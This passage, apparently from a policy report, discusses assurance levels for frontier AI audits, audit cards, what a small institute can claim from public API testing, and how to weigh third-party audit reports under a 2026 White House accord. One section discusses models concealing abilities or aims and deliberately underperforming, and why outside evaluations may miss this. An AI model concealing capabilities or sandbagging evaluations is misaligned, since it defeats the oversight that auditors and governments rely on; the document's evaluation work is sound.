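These assurance levels describe how far readers can trust an evaluation's conclusion. They are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' proposed access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. The two scales also divide access differently, since AAL-1 includes word probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2.

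In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn had some features of AAL-2, but METR was studying the pace of the company's research, not a model's safeguards. The British institute's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were shorter than the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

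### AEF-1 and audit cards

AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators must have enough technical access to assess "the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For independence, *Frontier AI Auditing* also requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on the results and that the evaluator disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

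The access condition is vague, but it is useful because it depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. A customer account may be enough to compare a model's refusals in two languages, but far too little to investigate hidden aims. An institute could therefore meet the condition for one claim and not for another. A shared standard also saves time, because evaluators and companies have fewer terms to negotiate.

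An evaluator could meet these conditions and still publish a score that readers cannot interpret. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes attaching a short statement of context to each evaluation. The statement should cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and who paid them. It can also list changes that would make the result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the model.

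Imagine a small institute that tests a foreign company's model in English and Kiswahili. Its card might read:

- **Auditors:** four staff and three Kiswahili speakers, none with financial ties to the developer
- **Subject:** the public version of the model, with all safeguards on
- **Access:** a paid API account that returned text and a summary of the model's reasoning, without word probabilities or internal documents
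- **Resources:** 15 working days and $8,000 of queries
- **Integrity:** the institute chose the model and paid for the tests, and the developer saw no draft
- **Expiry:** when the developer changes the model or its filters, or after three months

This institute falls below AAL-1 because it cannot switch off the filters, compare several versions of the model or read anything the company has not published. The scale therefore has no level for the access that most national institutes can count on. The institute can still make some well-supported claims.

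### Five claims from a public API

The figures in this table are invented.

| Claim | Wording the evidence allows | Access a stronger version needs | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a given dangerous task | "The public model took over our test network in 3 of 10 runs, without human help." | To find the limits of its ability: a version without safeguards, fine-tuning and more time | A memorised solution, a fault in the network or the scoring, unnoticed help from staff |
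| Its refusals are weaker in Kiswahili | "On 400 matched requests, harmful replies were 6 percentage points more common in Kiswahili than in English, give or take 3.5." | To find the cause: a switch for the filters, and activations | Translations that changed the requests, uneven grading, a gap that disappears when other speakers reword the requests |
| Its harmful-reply rate is below a bound | "For requests drawn at random from this bank, the rate was below 0.7% during our test, with 95% confidence." | To cover ordinary use: records of real conversations. To measure very rare replies: word probabilities | Harmful replies that the graders missed, near-duplicate prompts, a change of model during the test |
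| It cannot do the task | "The public model failed all 50 of our attempts, with these tools and this budget." | A version without refusal training, fine-tuning, full written reasoning and the developer's own results, which would still support only an inference | One verified success by anybody |
| It is not concealing abilities or aims | No assurance. At most: "We saw no signs of concealment, but our methods could easily have missed them." | Activations, training data, fine-tuning and earlier versions, which would still not settle the question | An ability that appears after fine-tuning, or good evidence that the model misrepresented what it knew or intended |

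**The model can do the task.** One verified run would be enough to support this claim, and three make a fluke less likely. Testing through a public account has an advantage, because the safeguards were on and the result shows what a paying customer can do. Staff should repeat the attack with different passwords and machine names, in case the model had memorised a solution. If the attack still works, the finding is hard to dispute, though the model may be able to do much more than the safeguards allowed.

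**Its refusals are weaker in Kiswahili.** In the imagined test, 38 requests drew harmful help only in Kiswahili and 14 only in English. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but poor translation or uneven grading could, as in the Network's joint tests. Even if the institute rules these out, it cannot tell whether the weakness comes from the model's training or from a filter that works poorly in Kiswahili. The developer needs to know which it is to fix the problem, but the public uses the combined system either way. An auditor with full access to the weights but no Kiswahili speakers would be less able to make this claim.

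**The model's harmful-reply rate is below a bound.** The institute found two harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the rate. It has to describe the prompt bank in enough detail for readers to judge it, even if it keeps the prompts secret. It should also fix the rules for choosing and grading prompts before it sees any replies. Otherwise, staff could drop awkward cases until the rate looked acceptable. Even an accurately measured rate may differ from the rate in ordinary use, and only the developer has the conversation records that could show by how much.

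**It cannot do the task.** Fifty failures cannot prove inability, so the institute has to word this result carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example of cautious wording for AAL-1, in which the auditor, after three weeks of API access, "found no evidence" that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The wording is accurate, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that the system cannot help. An institute can reduce that risk by stating the limits in the same sentence as the result, and by adding whether the model refused, hit a filter or tried and failed.

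**It is not concealing abilities or aims.** A model that conceals things well may produce the same transcripts as one that conceals nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for risks that API testing alone cannot identify. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors would use a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. Even with access to activations, detectors trained on one kind of lie often miss others. Higher levels are also better at exposing a dishonest company than a deceptive model. An AAL-3 audit could still miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods. An institute with only a public API should decline to give this assurance, even if a minister asks for it.

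*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do. The imagined institute could ask for a version of the model without filters and publish the company's response. If the company refused, the government would know that a specific question remains open because the company chose not to help answer it. The refusal would not show that the model is dangerous, since the company may have legitimate security concerns.

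### Using evidence that others gathered

The institute can fill some of these gaps with other people's work. Developers publish safety reports, other governments sometimes publish tests, and American companies are about to hire more outside auditors.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and give the findings to an independent committee of the board.

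The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, long before the auditor produces any findings that a foreign institute could use.

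Under the accord, auditors mainly assess whether a company's controls work. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company tests whether each of its models will help with chemical weapons, and acts on the results. This supports a claim about the company's procedures, but it does not show that the tests would find every dangerous ability or that the filters work in Kiswahili. The imagined institute could use the auditor's report as background for its own language tests, but not in place of them.

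The institute may also have trouble getting the report. Under the accord, the findings go to the company's board, so a foreign government may need the company's permission to read them. It could ask for a redacted version along with an audit card, which would expose few trade secrets.

#### What to check before relying on a report

The most basic check is whether the auditor examined the model that people in the institute's country use. AAL-2 in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a statistical signature of the model's behaviour, which auditors can compare with the deployed version. If the auditor shared the signature and the prompts used to produce it, the institute could make the same comparison through its own account. A match would be evidence that the audit covered the model available to the public.

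The institute then has to find out what the auditor omitted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai also notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An institute should check the auditor's qualifications and methods, which risks were excluded, whether the company had the right to edit the report, and whether the auditor helped to design the controls it assessed.

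Calling an auditor "independent" does not establish who chose and paid it. Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not, as with regulators and journalists. By those definitions, the accord promises external auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "third-party" more loosely, to include firms that the developer pays, so the institute should check the contract rather than rely on the label.

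Who paid for an audit matters less when the finding goes against the client's interest. If an auditor paid by OpenAI reports that an OpenAI model can build a working cyberattack, the institute can probably act on the finding before repeating the test. If the same auditor reports finding nothing, the report needs more scrutiny, because the auditor may want another contract, and even an honest auditor may not have looked hard enough.

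Several clean reports may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If three evaluators each have a 50% chance of missing an ability, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If they use the same prompts and software, that chance may be as high as 50%. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists independence of method among the benefits of outside assessments. An institute should check that two evaluators' methods were independent before it counts the second report as confirmation of the first.

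When an institute uses somebody else's finding, it should state the source in the claim. For example, it could write, "An auditor the developer hired reports that the model failed this task after fine-tuning. We confirmed that the public model matches the auditor's signature, but we could not repeat the test." A government can then see which part the institute checked itself. If the institute wrote only that "evaluations found no evidence" of the ability, it would be endorsing work it had not seen.

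### Objections to the scheme

A numbered level may make weak evidence look official. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that an AAL-1 assessment would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, but a company could still advertise that it had "achieved AAL-1". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is New York City's law on hiring software, which Cen and Alur also discuss. The audits that the law requires appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

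Defenders of the levels can reply that companies already advertise outside tests, usually without a common way to compare them. A label with a list of what the auditor could have missed is better than an unexplained "independently tested", and an AAL-1 assessment is better evidence than the company's word alone. This is a good reply as long as the list stays with the label, but people writing headlines or ministerial briefings will probably leave the list out.

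The levels also combine several things in one number. An evaluator might have the model access of AAL-2, the time of AAL-1 and no information about the company. Calling this evaluation "AAL-2" would be misleading, and calling it "AAL-1" would hide useful access. An audit card lists each item separately. Institutes would do better to publish the exact claim with a card, and to state a level only if the evaluation meets all of that level's conditions.

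Another objection is that the people who propose such schemes may not be impartial. Auditors gain if governments come to expect audits, especially when each costs more than $1 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a corresponding author, Miles Brundage, at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and some co-authors at evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Desai's firm sells AI assurance. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk.

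These interests are a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but they don't make the proposals wrong. People who know how to audit a frontier model will often do it for a living. Many of the co-authors also work at universities. The paper proposes rules that would constrain auditors, including public registers of financial interests, limits on consulting for the same client and an official oversight body. It also warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

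Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, so that no auditor depends on one client. Auditors would then have less incentive to please a particular company. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and developers as a group could still favour lenient auditors unless someone else chose who received the money. A public institute with its own budget avoids this conflict, although it too has an interest in showing that its work is needed.

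Audits may also be too slow. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate lapse automatically when the model or its safeguards change, with automated monitoring to detect them. That would stop people from relying on an old result but would not produce a new one. If a developer updates its model every month and an AAL-2 audit takes three months, the public model will usually have no valid certificate. The imagined institute's language test takes 15 working days, but after each update its staff could repeat the most important parts in a few days.
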